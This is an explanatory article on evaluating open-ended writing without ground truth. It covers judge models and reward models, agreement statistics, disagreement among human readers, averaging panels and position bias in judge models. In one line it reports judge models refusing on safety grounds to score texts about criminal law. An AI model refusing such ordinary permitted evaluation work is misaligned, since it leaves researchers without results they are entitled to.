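# Judging open-ended writing without ground truth

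## Judging writing when there is no answer key

Open-ended writing is writing for which many different texts would be acceptable, such as an essay, a short story, a scene of dialogue or a chatbot's reply to a request for advice. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that it makes up 56.4% of real use of language models, the systems behind chatbots. Nobody can look up whether a piece of open-ended writing is good, so its quality rests on a verdict from either a reader (a person who scores or compares texts) or a judge model (a language model prompted or trained to do the same).

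A ground truth is a standard of correctness that does not depend on the marker's opinion. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues wrote 80 test questions for chatbots in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023). One gives the function f(x) = 4x³ − 9x − 14 and asks for f(2). Its ground truth is 0, so a one-line program can mark it. Another asks for an engaging blog post about a trip to Hawaii, which has no ground truth, and two good posts might not share a sentence. Stories have no ground truth either. *LitBench* (2025), a paper on comparing stories from a Reddit forum, points out that writers who start from the same prompt may produce different and equally valid stories. Outside evidence can settle the factual claims in a chatbot's reply, but not whether the reply is interesting, detailed enough or suitably cautious.

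BLEU and ROUGE, two older automatic measures, score a text by its overlap with a reference text, which helps little when a good answer can look nothing like the reference. Judge models also do worse without a reference answer. In *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation*, Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026) tested eight judge set-ups, including GPT-5.2 and Qwen3-Max. When asked whether a long piece of reasoning had reached the right answer, the judges were right 55% of the time without a reference answer and 82% of the time with one. Creative writing had no suitable reference answers, and the judges matched the readers' preference in about 58% of pairs, where guessing gives 50%.

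### Why models took over the reading

Researchers use language models to judge writing mainly because of the cost of human judges. Zheng and colleagues, who gave the practice its usual name, "LLM-as-a-judge", called human evaluation "exceptionally slow and costly". Their own study used 58 people, mostly graduate students, to collect about 3,000 votes. They found that GPT-4 agreed with these readers about as often as the readers agreed with one another, so they proposed it as a substitute. Chen and colleagues paid experts about $2,260 to score 640 long reports, or roughly $3.50 a report. A laboratory can afford that for a single test, but not for a test it wants to repeat with every new version of a model.

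Training a model requires far more judgments than testing it. Models have improved a great deal at mathematics and programming by training against automatic checkers that mark answers correct or incorrect. *StoryAlign* (2026) contrasts these subjects with writing, which has no standard solution to check against. A model learning to write therefore needs a judge to score its work. The judge in *RLMR* (2025), a paper on training models for creative writing, learned from 200,000 examples in which a person had picked the better of two texts.

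Those 200,000 choices are at least fixed in advance. In reinforcement learning, the writer model produces several texts for a prompt, a judge scores them, and the training program adjusts the model to make texts like the high scorers more likely. The model writes new texts at every step, so nobody can collect the verdicts beforehand. If it writes eight texts per prompt and the judge compares every pair, one prompt takes 28 comparisons. A run of 1,000 steps then takes 28,000 comparisons, even with one prompt per step and one criterion. Motwani and colleagues trained for more than 1,000 steps and consider human annotation impractical for this.

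Studies of the judges themselves can be even larger. *JudgeProfile* (Cao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) made 182.7 million calls to 21 judge models.

### One judgement, step by step

Take the Hawaii blog post, and suppose two chatbots have each written one.

1. The researcher writes a prompt for the judge. It contains the original request and says what sort of verdict the judge should return. Zheng and colleagues ask for an impartial judgement that considers helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and level of detail.
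2. The researcher adds the material: one post if the judge is to give a score, both if it is to compare them. Some set-ups supply a longer list and ask for a ranking.
3. A rubric may follow, meaning a written list of criteria for this kind of text. Many set-ups leave it out, and the judge then works from the general instructions.
4. The judge writes a short explanation of the strengths and weaknesses it finds.
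5. The judge ends with a verdict in a fixed format, such as a letter for the better post, a third letter for a tie, or a number from 1 to 10. A program picks out the verdict and discards the rest.

Some judges skip the fourth step. Reward models, the most common judges in training, usually take a prompt and a text and return a numerical score without an explanation. The fifth step can also fail. In Chen and colleagues' study, some long documents exceeded a model's input limit, and some judges refused on safety grounds to score texts about criminal law. The researchers counted all such cases as wrong.

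Pairwise judging compares two texts, and pointwise judging scores one text by itself. Pointwise judging requires fewer judgments. Six chatbots answering 80 questions produce 480 answers to score but 1,200 pairs to compare, or 2,400 if the judge sees each pair in both orders. However, *UniCreative* (2026), another paper on training creative writers, observes that a score such as "8/10" is ambiguous without a fixed reference. Zheng and colleagues add that pointwise scores can miss small differences between two texts and are likely to shift more than comparisons do when the judge model changes.

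Scores and comparisons can be converted into each other. For example, the text with the higher score can be treated as the winner of a comparison. For first-turn questions, GPT-4's scores and direct comparisons gave the same winner in 97% of the pairs where neither method produced a tie. Agreement fell to 70% when Zheng and colleagues included ties, which they defined to include comparisons whose result flipped when the texts swapped places.

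Going the other way, a model can learn to score from comparisons alone. The judge in *RLMR* did so through the Bradley–Terry model, a formula that turns the difference between two scores into the probability that a reader prefers text A to text B:

$$P(A \text{ preferred}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(s_A - s_B)}}$$

When two pieces of writing have equal scores, each has a predicted 50% chance of being preferred, and a lead of 2 raises the higher-scoring piece's chance to 88%. Adding 100 to every score doesn't change these predictions, so a single score from such a judge is meaningful only when compared with another.

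### Counting agreement

Checking a judge against readers, or readers against one another, starts with how often two of them reach the same verdict. The raw percentage flatters them, because two people tossing coins would agree on half of all pairs. Cohen's kappa, which dates from 1960, corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{\text{observed agreement} - \text{chance agreement}}{1 - \text{chance agreement}}$$

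The agreement score is 1 when readers always agree and 0 when they agree only as often as expected by chance. Chance agreement depends on how often each reader picks each side. Suppose two readers compare 100 pairs of stories and agree on 70 of them.

| How each reader chooses | Both pick A | Both pick B | They differ | Chance agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A in 50% of pairs | 35 | 35 | 30 | 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.50 | 0.20 / 0.50 = 0.40 |
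| A in 80% of pairs | 65 | 5 | 30 | 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68 | 0.02 / 0.32 ≈ 0.06 |

The same thing happens with real data. *Challenges and Misinterpretations of Cohen's Kappa in Agreement Studies in Ophthalmology* (Kowalska, Holz and colleagues, 2026) describes two examiners who checked the left eyes of 60 dogs and passed or failed each dog for breeding. They agreed on 53 dogs, or 88%. Nearly every dog passed, so chance agreement was 0.86 and kappa was only 0.18. When the researchers rearranged the data so that passes and failures were about even, the same 53 agreements gave a kappa of 0.77.

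When readers compare pairs of texts, kappa therefore depends on how their verdicts are labeled. Suppose story A always comes from a new model and story B from an old one, and each of the two readers prefers the new model in 80% of pairs. Labeling their verdicts by model gives the kappa of 0.06 in the table. Now suppose the researcher had shuffled the order within each pair, using the same order for both readers, and labels the same verdicts by whether each reader chose the first or the second text shown. Each reader now picks "first" about half the time, and kappa is about 0.40. Both figures are correct. The higher one counts the readers' shared preference for the new model as agreement, while the lower one measures only whether they agree about which pairs are the exceptions. A kappa for writing comparisons is hard to interpret unless the researchers report how they labeled the verdicts.

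This form of kappa works for two readers choosing between categories. For larger groups and graded scales, researchers often use Krippendorff's alpha, which *K-Alpha Calculator* (Marzi, Balzano and Marchiori, 2024) defines as 1 minus the ratio of observed to expected disagreement. It can be used with any number of readers and with missing scores. On a numerical scale, it can also weight disagreements by their squared size, so that an 8 against a 7 counts 1 and an 8 against a 2 counts 36. The customary advice is to trust data with an alpha of 0.80 or more, to draw only tentative conclusions between 0.67 and 0.80, and to suspect the raters or the rating scheme below 0.67. With stories, a low alpha may instead mean that the readers understood the scheme but liked different stories, and alpha alone doesn't show which explanation is right.

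### What counts as a bias

Ideally, a judge's verdict depends only on how well each text does its task. In *Toward robust LLM-based judges*, Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026) call a judge biased if its verdicts shift systematically when something irrelevant to the task changes but the quality of the texts stays the same. They distinguish bias from plain error. A judge that accepts 7 as the square root of 36 has missed a mistake, but not necessarily because an irrelevant feature misled it.

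JudgeBiasBench, a benchmark from March 2026, covers 12 biases in four groups. It starts from pairs of chatbot replies where human annotators already marked the better one.

| Group | Biases | How the researchers plant the feature |
|---|---|---|
| Superficial quality | Length, authority (citations), beauty (formatting), assertiveness, sycophancy, sentiment, concreteness | Rewrite both replies so that the worse one has the feature and the better one lacks it |
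| Context | Bandwagon, superficial reflection | Claim that most people prefer the worse reply, or insert "wait, let me think" between the two so that the second looks like a correction |
| Presentation | Position | Show the worse reply first |
| Diversity | Gender, race | Open the better reply with a statement of the writer's identity |

Rewriting a reply can accidentally change its quality, so a second, stronger model rechecks the rewritten and identity-marked pairs. The researchers drop any pair in which this model no longer rates the annotators' chosen reply as better.

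Sensitivity is the share of a judge's initially correct verdicts that become wrong after the change. If a judge gets 80 of 100 pairs right before the change and then gets 20 of those 80 wrong, its sensitivity is 25%. Across all the biases that applied to each judge, Zhou and colleagues measured sensitivities from about 10% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 42% for Prometheus-7B, a small model trained specifically for judging. Accuracy on the unchanged pairs did not reliably predict sensitivity. Two reward models both scored about 83% on those pairs, but their sensitivities were 11% and 23%.

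Starting from correct verdicts keeps a judge's ignorance from being counted as bias, but it only works when there is a correct verdict. JudgeBiasBench treats a verdict as correct when it matches the annotators' label, and its examples of the 12 biases all use the question of whether 0.9 is larger than 0.11. In *BIASSCOPE*, Lai, Ou and colleagues (2026) built a system that searches for unknown biases, and they likewise confirmed its finds on questions with objectively right answers, because subjective preferences would have added noise. When readers are evenly split between two stories, no verdict is correct, so this method cannot be used. Position bias can still be detected without knowing which story is better, because a judge that prefers whichever story comes first contradicts itself when the stories are swapped.

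Someone also has to decide which features of a text a judge should ignore. Few people would defend a verdict that depends on the order of two texts or on a sentence announcing the writer's race, but length and style are less clear-cut. Zheng and colleagues ask their judge to consider depth and level of detail and, a few lines later, not to let length influence it, although adding detail adds length. Sentiment is on the list of 12 biases, which is right for arithmetic, since a cheerful tone is no evidence that 0.11 exceeds 0.9. But the professional evaluators behind the creative-writing pairs that Chen and colleagues used were scoring creativity, style and emotional resonance, so tone was part of the quality they were judging.

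Cao and colleagues compared 17 collections of paired replies and found that wordier replies tended to win in Nectar and lose in PPE Best-of-K. They also found that judge models often agree about a text's qualities but disagree about how good it is. In one case, 19 judges split 8 to 11 over which of two workout plans was better, although all 19 rated the same plan more specific and all 18 that gave a consistent answer rated the other more insightful. Calling a preference for specific or long writing a bias implies that the feature should count for less, or for nothing, and the two plans alone can't show whether it should. Anyone who claims a length or style bias therefore has to say which readers' preferences set the standard.

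The same difficulty affects the generator-verifier gap, the idea that a model can recognise the better of two stories even when it cannot reliably write one as good. If so, training the model on its own verdicts could improve its writing. But it is unclear whether "judging is easier than writing" has a definite meaning when readers disagree about which story is better.

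## How far human readers agree about writing

Examiners worried about disagreement between readers long before language models marked essays. In the classic study, Diederich, French and Carlton's *Factors in Judgments of Writing Ability* (1961), 53 readers graded the same 300 papers by college freshmen. The readers were college English teachers, social scientists, natural scientists, writers and editors, lawyers and business executives. The researchers let them use their own standards to see how far opinions differ when nobody controls the grading.

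The scale had nine grades. Every paper received at least five different grades, and 94% received at least seven. With 53 readers, a few stray grades can fill the scale, so these counts make the disagreement look worse than it was. The correlation between readers is a better guide. It is 1 when two readers' grades rise and fall together exactly, and 0 when one reader's grades don't help predict the other's. The median correlation was 0.31. That is low, especially since the students' ability varied widely, which ought to make agreement easier.

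Diederich and colleagues then used factor analysis to look for groups of readers whose grades rose and fell together. They found a substantial core of agreement about the papers' general merit. Five "schools of thought" accounted for most of the systematic differences in standards. But more than half of the variation in grades came from random error or preferences unique to individual readers.

The schools seem to have valued different things. *Paul B. Diederich?* (Haswell, 2014) lists the five factors as ideas, mechanics, organization, wording and flavor. Diederich later built a weighted scoring scale from them, an ancestor of today's rubrics. Several critics, including Haswell, had called the 1961 study reductive. Haswell is kinder in the 2014 essay, and argues that Diederich meant the scale to give teachers a common vocabulary for settling their differences.

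The readers' schools of thought probably did not follow their professions. Readers in each field agreed slightly better with the English teachers than with one another. If lawyers, for example, had a standard of their own, they should have agreed best with other lawyers. The English teachers had the most practice, so perhaps they graded more consistently, which would make them agree better with all the other readers.

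An earlier and much smaller study had similar results. In *A Factor Analysis of English Essay Readers*, Torgerson and Green (1950) analyzed 20 readers' marks on 38 essays and found one large general factor, which indicates considerable agreement. They also found three weak groups of like-minded readers, but warned that these might be due to chance. The evidence for general agreement among readers is therefore stronger than the evidence for any particular way of grouping them.

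### Agreement on essays, arguments, jokes and reports

Some later studies of essays report much higher agreement. In *A School Student Essay Corpus for Analyzing Interactions of Argumentative Structure* (2024), two annotators scored 120 school essays on separate aspects of quality. Their agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, ranged from 0.77 for relevance to 0.95. They scored content and style very consistently, while relevance and structure seemed slightly more subjective.

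Ratings of arguments are at the other extreme, with low agreement. *Are Large Language Models Reliable Argument Quality Annotators?* (2024) describes how Wachsmuth and colleagues had arguments rated on 15 dimensions, including cogency (whether the premises are acceptable, relevant and sufficient), effectiveness (whether the argument persuades its audience) and overall quality. Raters marked each dimension as low, medium or high, so any two who disagreed were at least a full level apart. *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (Spangher, Ho and colleagues, 2026) gives the agreement among seven expert raters as an alpha of at most 0.22. The best-matched pair of raters reached 0.35 to 0.39, but on emotional appeal, over 304 texts, the best pair reached only 0.26.

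Those figures come from an appendix in which Spangher and colleagues collected published measurements of human agreement. They searched for studies matching 1,270 criteria for judging fiction, humor, news, mathematical exposition and other kinds of text, and found matches for 716. Agreement was high (0.80 or more) for 36 of these criteria, moderate (0.40 to 0.79) for 314 and low for 366. These totals are only a rough guide, and the individual entries are more informative. Many criteria share a study, and 131 of the low results come from one set of craft tests on 48 stories. Most of the studies measured something only loosely similar to the criterion.

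| What people judged | Readers | Items | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where an essay states its major claims | 3 annotators | 80 essays | kappa 0.88 |
| Whether a story passes a test of theme | 3 of 10 experts per story | 48 stories | kappa 0.66 |
| How suspenseful the sentences of a story are | 5 readers | 200 stories | alpha 0.52–0.57 |
| How readable a passage is | 7 readers | 30 passages | median pairwise kappa 0.50 |
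| How funny a text is | 7 joke writers | 80 texts | alpha 0.40 |
| Whether a story passes a test of coherence | 3 of 10 experts per story | 48 stories | kappa 0.27 |
| How original a joke is | 3 comedians | 240 jokes | kappa 0.19 |
| How funny a text is | 20 readers per text | 10,000 texts | alpha 0.12 |

People agree more about what a text contains than about how good it is. When three annotators looked for an essay's main claim, they almost always found the same one. It is hard to predict how much people will agree on other judgments. The experts agreed far less about coherence than about theme, even though coherence might seem more objective.

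Spangher and colleagues add that, for the criteria that are hardest to convey, the high agreement values in their tables come almost entirely from trained coders using a closed codebook (a fixed list of categories and definitions). Untrained raters, or raters with different politics, agree far less on the same concepts.

The largest set of expert comparisons is more recent and comes from *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (Lv, Zhou and colleagues, 2026). It covers 5,651 pairs of long research reports written by language models. Three experts judged each pair, from a group of 16 who all had at least a master's degree. Two experts agreed 71.4% of the time, and all three agreed on 57.8% of pairs, compared with the 25% expected if each had tossed a coin. Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two readers, was 0.428.

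Agreement varied by subject, with a kappa of 0.503 for law and regulation, 0.476 for science and technology, 0.371 for daily life and 0.348 for the arts. Lv and colleagues attribute the difference to law and science being more verifiable. They also treat 71.4% as a practical upper bound for a model trained on these labels. Their figures would probably have been higher for randomly selected reports, because they discarded weak reports and kept the best two for each question, so the experts mostly had to choose between two decent ones.

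These statistics measure agreement differently. If one reader always grades two points lower than another, their correlation is a perfect 1, but alpha is below 1 because the scores differ. The 0.31 for freshman papers therefore can't be ranked against the 0.22 for arguments, although both are poor.

### Trained writers and lay readers

The figures so far describe agreement within a single panel. Chakrabarty and Dhillon's *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (2026) compares two panels that judged the same texts and finds that they had different preferences.

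The researchers recruited 28 writers, of whom 27 had completed or were taking a Master of Fine Arts (MFA) in creative writing and one had a PhD in English. They imitated 50 acclaimed authors, such as Marilynne Robinson and George Saunders. For each author, a writer received 20 sample excerpts, a description of the style and a summary of one real passage, and then wrote that passage in 200 to 450 words. The pay was $75 and there was no time limit. Three writers imitated each author, producing 150 excerpts. Three language models from 2024 (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro) generated another 150 from the same instructions.

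For a second comparison, Chakrabarty and Dhillon fine-tuned GPT-4o on the complete works of 30 of the authors, except for the passage the model would have to imitate. This gave 90 more pairs of human and AI excerpts.

The 28 writers then served as expert readers, but never judged their own work. The lay readers were 131 college-educated people from the US and the UK, hired through Prolific. Each reader saw a human excerpt and an AI excerpt on the same content without knowing which was which, picked the better one, and defended the choice in two to five sentences with evidence from the texts. Three experts and five lay readers judged each pair, and the majority decided. In a separate task, readers also saw the original passage and picked the imitation closer to its style.

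| Share of pairs won by the AI excerpt | Trained writers | Lay readers |
|---|---|---|
| Better writing, prompted models | 17.3% | 56.0% |
| Better writing, fine-tuned model | 62.2% | 68.9% |
| Closer in style, prompted models | 28.0% | 47.3% |
| Closer in style, fine-tuned model | 81.1% | 80.0% |

The experts preferred the human writing in 82.7% of pairs when the models had only a prompt, but they preferred the AI writing after the models were fine-tuned. Chakrabarty and Dhillon suggest that fine-tuning removed the clichés, awkward phrases and overly ornamental language that had made the AI excerpts recognizable. The two rounds are not perfectly comparable, since the first covers 50 authors and three models and the second covers 30 authors and one model. Still, that difference would need to have a large effect to explain a swing of 45 percentage points.

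Lay readers chose the AI excerpt more often in both rounds, but the second round gives much stronger evidence that they preferred AI writing. They chose it in 84 of 150 pairs in the first round and 62 of 90 in the second. If they had no preference, chance would produce a split at least as uneven as the first about one time in six, and one as uneven as the second far less often. Chakrabarty and Dhillon describe the first-round result as showing no clear preference, although their abstract says that lay readers consistently preferred AI writing.

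Lay readers also disagreed with one another far more than the experts did. On writing quality, the experts' kappa was between 0.41 and 0.67, while the lay readers' was between 0.07 and 0.22. Lay majorities were therefore often narrow, and another five lay readers might well have reversed them.

The two groups gave different reasons. Lay readers praised writing that flowed well, was organized or was easy to follow. They called passages moving or powerful without explaining how they achieved that effect. One complained about the "unbearably long" sentences in an imitation of David Foster Wallace, who is known for very long sentences. The experts wrote more, 126 words on average against 79, and quoted more. They discussed the narrator's point of view, the characters' inner lives, imagery and syntax, and they marked down prose that explained too much. Two experts often picked out the same flaw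 independently. Both found one imitation of Annie Ernaux too expository, for instance. One complained that it kept spelling out the characters' class difference, and the other preferred the rival excerpt because it kept the reader guessing.

In another pair, an expert liked the "idiosyncratic narrative voice" of an excerpt full of internet slang because it made the character believable. A lay reader found it hard to grasp, had to reread it, and preferred the other excerpt's simple language.

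The experts had been through similar training, which could have produced their kappa of 0.6 whether or not the standards they learned were right. Their agreement therefore doesn't establish that they were detecting quality that the lay readers missed. One expert told the researchers in a later interview that MFA students tend to "have the same canon", and another compared the homogenizing effect of MFA programs to that of AI.

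### Noise, weights and taste

A low agreement figure can have at least three causes, each with different consequences for anyone training or testing a judge.

The first is noise. Readers get tired, skim, misread a sentence or change their minds for no reason. The expert comparisons of research reports would fit this explanation. Suppose all 16 experts had exactly the same opinion of every report, but each picked the wrong one at random in 17% of pairs. Any two of them would agree when both were right or both were wrong:

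$$0.83^2 + 0.17^2 \approx 0.72$$

That is almost exactly the agreement Lv and colleagues measured. Perfectly careful experts whose opinions differed on 29% of pairs would produce the same figure, so the percentage alone can't show which explanation is right.

Readers who share the same criteria may also weight them differently. Suppose two readers both give essay A 8 out of 10 for ideas and 5 for mechanics, and essay B 5 for ideas and 8 for mechanics. If the first reader counts ideas for 70% of the grade and mechanics for 30%, A gets 7.1 and B gets 5.9. If the second reader uses the opposite weights, B wins by the same margin. The readers choose different winners even though they agree on every score. The five factors from 1961 seem to reflect this kind of disagreement.

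Finally, readers may differ in taste, so that one sees a feature as a merit and another sees it as a fault. The slangy narrator may be an example, if the lay reader would have said, when pressed, that they disliked the voice itself. If they would have admitted that the voice is richer but said they cared more about clarity, they were weighting shared criteria differently.

Several kinds of evidence would help to separate these causes:

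- **Repeat readings.** The same readers judge the same pairs again some weeks later, once they have forgotten their answers. If a reader agrees with their own earlier verdicts only about as often as with other people's, noise explains nearly all the disagreement. If readers repeat themselves 95% of the time but match one another 71% of the time, most of it is a standing difference of opinion. Without repeat readings, random error and private preference look alike, which is presumably why the 1961 abstract lumps them together.
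- **Separate scores for each criterion.** If readers agree on the criteria but not on the overall verdict, they are probably using different weights. A researcher can estimate each reader's weights from one batch of texts and check whether they predict that reader's verdicts on a new batch.
- **Groups that hold up on new texts.** Noise doesn't sort people into camps, so a stable camp is evidence of different weights or tastes. The check on new texts matters. Seven raters form 21 pairs, and the best of 21 will look well matched partly by luck, as may have happened with the two argument raters who reached 0.35 to 0.39.
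- **A link to something else about the readers.** In a 2009 study of 332 viewers that Spangher and colleagues cite, whether people took Stephen Colbert's satire as sincere depended on their own politics. Random slips would not follow ideology.

By the last test, part of the disagreement between trained writers and lay readers is real. If lay readers shared the experts' preferences but judged less carefully, their results should have been on the same side of 50% as the experts' in both rounds, but closer to it. Instead, they slightly preferred the AI excerpts when the experts strongly preferred the human ones, and after fine-tuning they preferred the AI excerpts more strongly than the experts did. Neither result is conclusive by itself, but the readers' stated reasons are consistent with a real difference in preferences. Noise may still explain much of the disagreement among lay readers.

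The weight one person gives to each criterion can also shift. In the interviews, one of the trained writers admitted to having been "looking primarily for just readability", which is the lay readers' criterion, and on reflection worried about having chosen the easier text over the more unusual one.

Agreement among readers who were trained until they agreed is less informative than it looks. If agreement rises after readers discuss examples, they may have cleared up a misunderstanding of the task, or they may have learned to apply the trainer's taste instead of their own. Either could explain the high agreement figures for coders with codebooks.

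### What averaging does, and what it hides

The usual remedy for unreliable readers is to use more of them. To see why it works, suppose each score is the sum of two parts: the merit of the text, which all readers perceive alike, and a deviation peculiar to that reader. Let r be the share of the variation in scores that comes from merit. This is also the correlation to expect between two single readers. When k readers' scores go into an average, the merit part stays the same, but independent deviations partly cancel and their variance shrinks to 1/k of its size. The reliability of the average is therefore

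$$R_k = \frac{r}{r + \frac{1-r}{k}} = \frac{k\,r}{1 + (k-1)\,r}$$

The Spearman–Brown formula gives the expected correlation between the average scores of two separate panels, each with k readers from the same population. If single readers correlate at 0.2, two panels of three should correlate at 0.6/1.4 = 0.43, and two panels of ten at 2.0/2.8 = 0.71.

| Correlation between single readers | 3 readers | 10 readers | 50 readers |
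|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.53 | 0.85 |
| 0.20 | 0.43 | 0.71 | 0.93 |
| 0.31 | 0.57 | 0.82 | 0.96 |
| 0.60 | 0.82 | 0.94 | 0.99 |

The third row uses the median correlation from 1961. Two of those readers typically barely agreed, but the average grade from all 53 would have ranked the papers very dependably. But high reliability takes many readers when agreement is this low. If the correlation between two readers is 0.2, it takes 16 readers to reach a reliability of 0.80 and 36 to reach 0.90.

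The formula also means that readers can't interpret an agreement figure without knowing whether it describes one rater or the whole panel. In one study in Spangher and colleagues' tables, 66 people rated how sarcastic a synthetic voice sounded. The same ratings had a reliability of 0.15 for a single rater and 0.92 for the average of all 66.

Averaging cancels deviations only if they are independent. If half the readers love a story for the reason the other half hate it, the disagreement remains however many readers are added from both halves. Suppose half the readers give a strange, demanding story 9 out of 10 and the other half give it 3. Its average is 6, the same as for a bland story that everyone scores 6. With 1,000 readers, the average would be a precise 6 that matches nobody's opinion of the strange story.

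A panel can have high reliability even when its readers are split into camps whose judgments are unrelated. For example, if ten readers form two camps of five, with a correlation of 0.6 between members of the same camp and 0 between members of different camps, the average correlation over all 45 pairs of readers is 0.27. The Spearman-Brown formula then gives a panel reliability of 0.78. Many studies would accept that figure, although one camp's opinion of a text doesn't help predict the other's.

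The imitations of famous authors show how this could happen in practice. Experts preferred the human writer to the prompted model in 82.7% of pairs, while lay readers did so in 44%. Averaging the two gives 63%, a modest human lead that reflects neither group's judgment. More lay readers on the panel would have brought the average closer to an even split, and more experts would have widened the human lead, so the result depends partly on the mix of readers chosen. Researchers can avoid this problem by reporting each group separately if they know what the groups are. When the groups don't match any visible category, as seems to have been the case with the 1961 schools of thought, researchers have to look for them in the correlations between readers' judgments.

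### Pooled creativity ratings and other high figures

The most hopeful evidence about expert agreement comes from research on creativity. The psychologist Teresa Amabile introduced the consensual assessment technique, now a standard method in that field. Several experts independently rate a set of works from their own field, each using their own idea of what is creative, and the researcher pools the scores. This avoids having to define creativity in words, and because the experts don't confer, they can't copy whoever is most confident.

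Spangher and colleagues list a 2008 study by Kaufman and colleagues in which ten poets rated the creativity of 205 poems and reached an alpha of 0.83. This is a figure for the pooled ratings. Running the Spearman–Brown formula backwards gives the correlation between single poets:

$$r = \frac{0.83}{10 - 9 \times 0.83} \approx 0.33$$

That is about the same as the 0.31 for freshman papers. The poets' average rating was reliable, but one poet's rating only weakly predicted another's.

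A 2004 study by Baer and colleagues, in the same tables, found stronger agreement. Thirteen expert judges rated the creativity of student writing, and the correlations between pairs of judges ran from 0.66 to 0.79, which is high even without pooling ratings. The more likely reason is that these judges were all experts assessing one named quality, whereas the readers of the 1961 freshman papers came from six fields and had no agreed idea of what the grade was for. A wide range of ability among the students may also have helped, but the 1961 papers covered a wide range too.

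Fiction readers can agree well too. In *Stitching random text fragments into long-form narratives*, Pham, Russell and colleagues (2025) had a language model assemble short stories mostly from sentences copied from randomly chosen human books. Three annotators compared 20 of these stories with ordinary AI stories written from the same prompts. Their agreement (alpha) was 0.81 for language use, 0.75 for plot, 0.73 for overall interest, 0.58 for development and 0.52 for creativity.

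An alpha of 0.81 would meet the usual standard for reliable data, but it comes from only 20 pairs of stories, and the stories in each pair were unusually easy to tell apart. One was a patchwork of published prose with abrupt changes of tone, and the other was a model's normal output. Readers who agree about these pairs might still disagree about two competent stories in similar styles, which is closer to the choice Lv and colleagues gave their experts.

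Creativity had the lowest of the five figures, at 0.52. This isn't directly comparable to the poets' 0.83, because Pham and colleagues measured agreement between individual readers, while the poets' figure is for a panel of ten. If more readers agreed with each other at the same 0.52 level, the figure for a panel of ten would be about 0.92.

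## Position bias, the preference for a slot

When a judge model compares two stories, it has a position bias if it tends to prefer whichever story is in a particular slot, such as the first. Swapping the stories can reveal this bias without any ground truth, because a story's quality doesn't depend on its slot.

A judge may also change its verdict at random, so one swap isn't enough to prove a bias. *Judging the Judges* (2024) therefore measures whether a judge repeats its verdict when given the same prompt again, whether it picks the same winner after a swap, and whether its changed verdicts favor one slot.

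The problem became known in 2023, when Zheng and colleagues reported it in their paper on judge models. Wang, Li and colleagues showed in *Large Language Models Are Not Fair Evaluators* that changing the order of the answers could change which chatbot ranked higher.

### The slot as a bonus

Position bias can be modeled as a bonus for one slot. Let d be the judge's real preference for the text in the first slot over the text in the second, and let b be the bonus for being first:

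$$P(\text{first text wins}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(d + b)}}$$

This formula adds one term, b, to the Bradley–Terry formula. *DIAL* (Cai, Fan and colleagues, 2026) fits it to 21 judge models. Swapping the texts reverses the sign of d but does not change b. A negative b means the judge favors the second slot.

Suppose a judge prefers text A to text B by 0.3 and gives whichever text comes first a slot bonus of 0.5. When A comes first, its advantage is 0.3 + 0.5 = 0.8, and it wins 69% of the time. When B comes first, B's advantage is −0.3 + 0.5 = 0.2, so B wins 55% of the time and A wins 45%. Averaged over both orders, A wins 57.0% of the time, very close to the 57.4% it would win with no slot bonus.

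Averaging works less well when the bonus is large. With d = 1 and b = 2, A wins 95% of the time in the first slot and 27% in the second. The average is 61%, but the unbiased figure is 73%. Cai and colleagues avoid this error by working with the log-odds of A winning, which are d + b = 3 in the first slot and d − b = −1 in the second. Their average is 1, which is d, and half the gap between them is 2, which is b.

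Researchers often turn off a judge's randomness so that the same prompt always produces the same verdict. The judge then picks the first text whenever d + b is above zero. In the first example, the sum is positive in both orders (0.8 and 0.2), so the judge picks the first text both times and its verdicts show no preference for A. This happens to every pair where b is larger than the size of d, while the order never changes the winner if d is larger. Position bias therefore affects close pairs most, a pattern that *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports in its review of judge biases.

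The model also helps to separate bias from noise. A judge with no slot bonus that picks A with probability p on each reading will contradict itself after a swap with probability 2p(1 − p), which is never more than 50%. *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) tested four families of open models from 2024 and found that the winner changed after a swap in 55.4% of pairs overall and 78.8% for Gemma 2. Noise alone can't explain rates that high. The judges picked the first answer 77.8% of the time, almost exactly the 77.7% expected if every change favored the first slot (50% plus half of 55.4%).

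### How strong the bias is

*PRIMEAPE* (Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) measured position bias across five criteria and seven languages. Five models answered each of 243 instructions, which included open questions, requests for advice and, in English, news articles to summarize. Pairing the answers gave 2,205 comparisons after annotators rejected some. For each pair, one annotator decided which answer was more relevant, natural, truthful and safe, and which was better overall, with ties allowed. Twelve judge models then answered the same five questions about each pair in both orders.

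| Criterion | Same verdict after the swap | First slot won both times | Second slot won both times | A tie in one order only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance | 61.9% | 17.9% | 2.9% | 17.3% |
| Naturalness | 65.5% | 13.2% | 8.6% | 12.7% |
| Truthfulness | 61.9% | 13.1% | 2.4% | 22.6% |
| Safety | 64.2% | 14.3% | 1.9% | 19.6% |
| Overall quality | 70.3% | 16.4% | 5.4% | 7.9% |

On average, the judges favored the first slot on every criterion. Swapping the order left 70.3% of their verdicts on overall quality unchanged, the highest share for any criterion, but only because they seldom switched between a tie and a winner. They reversed the winner on overall quality in 21.8% of pairs, as often as on naturalness and more often than on the other three criteria.

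The preference for the first slot also varied by language. Mikhailov and colleagues counted a win for the first slot as +1, a win for the second as −1 and a tie as 0. The average was about 0.2 in English, Norwegian and Spanish, 0.11 in Urdu, and between 0.07 and 0.09 in Hindi, Yoruba and French. They caution against attributing these differences to language alone. The English answers, for instance, mostly came from older models and covered more tasks.

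The annotators may have had a slot preference too. Leaving out ties, they chose the answer labeled A in 58% to 64% of cases on every criterion except safety. The A answers may have been better, but each pair had only one annotator, so nobody judged the same pair with the answers swapped to test this.

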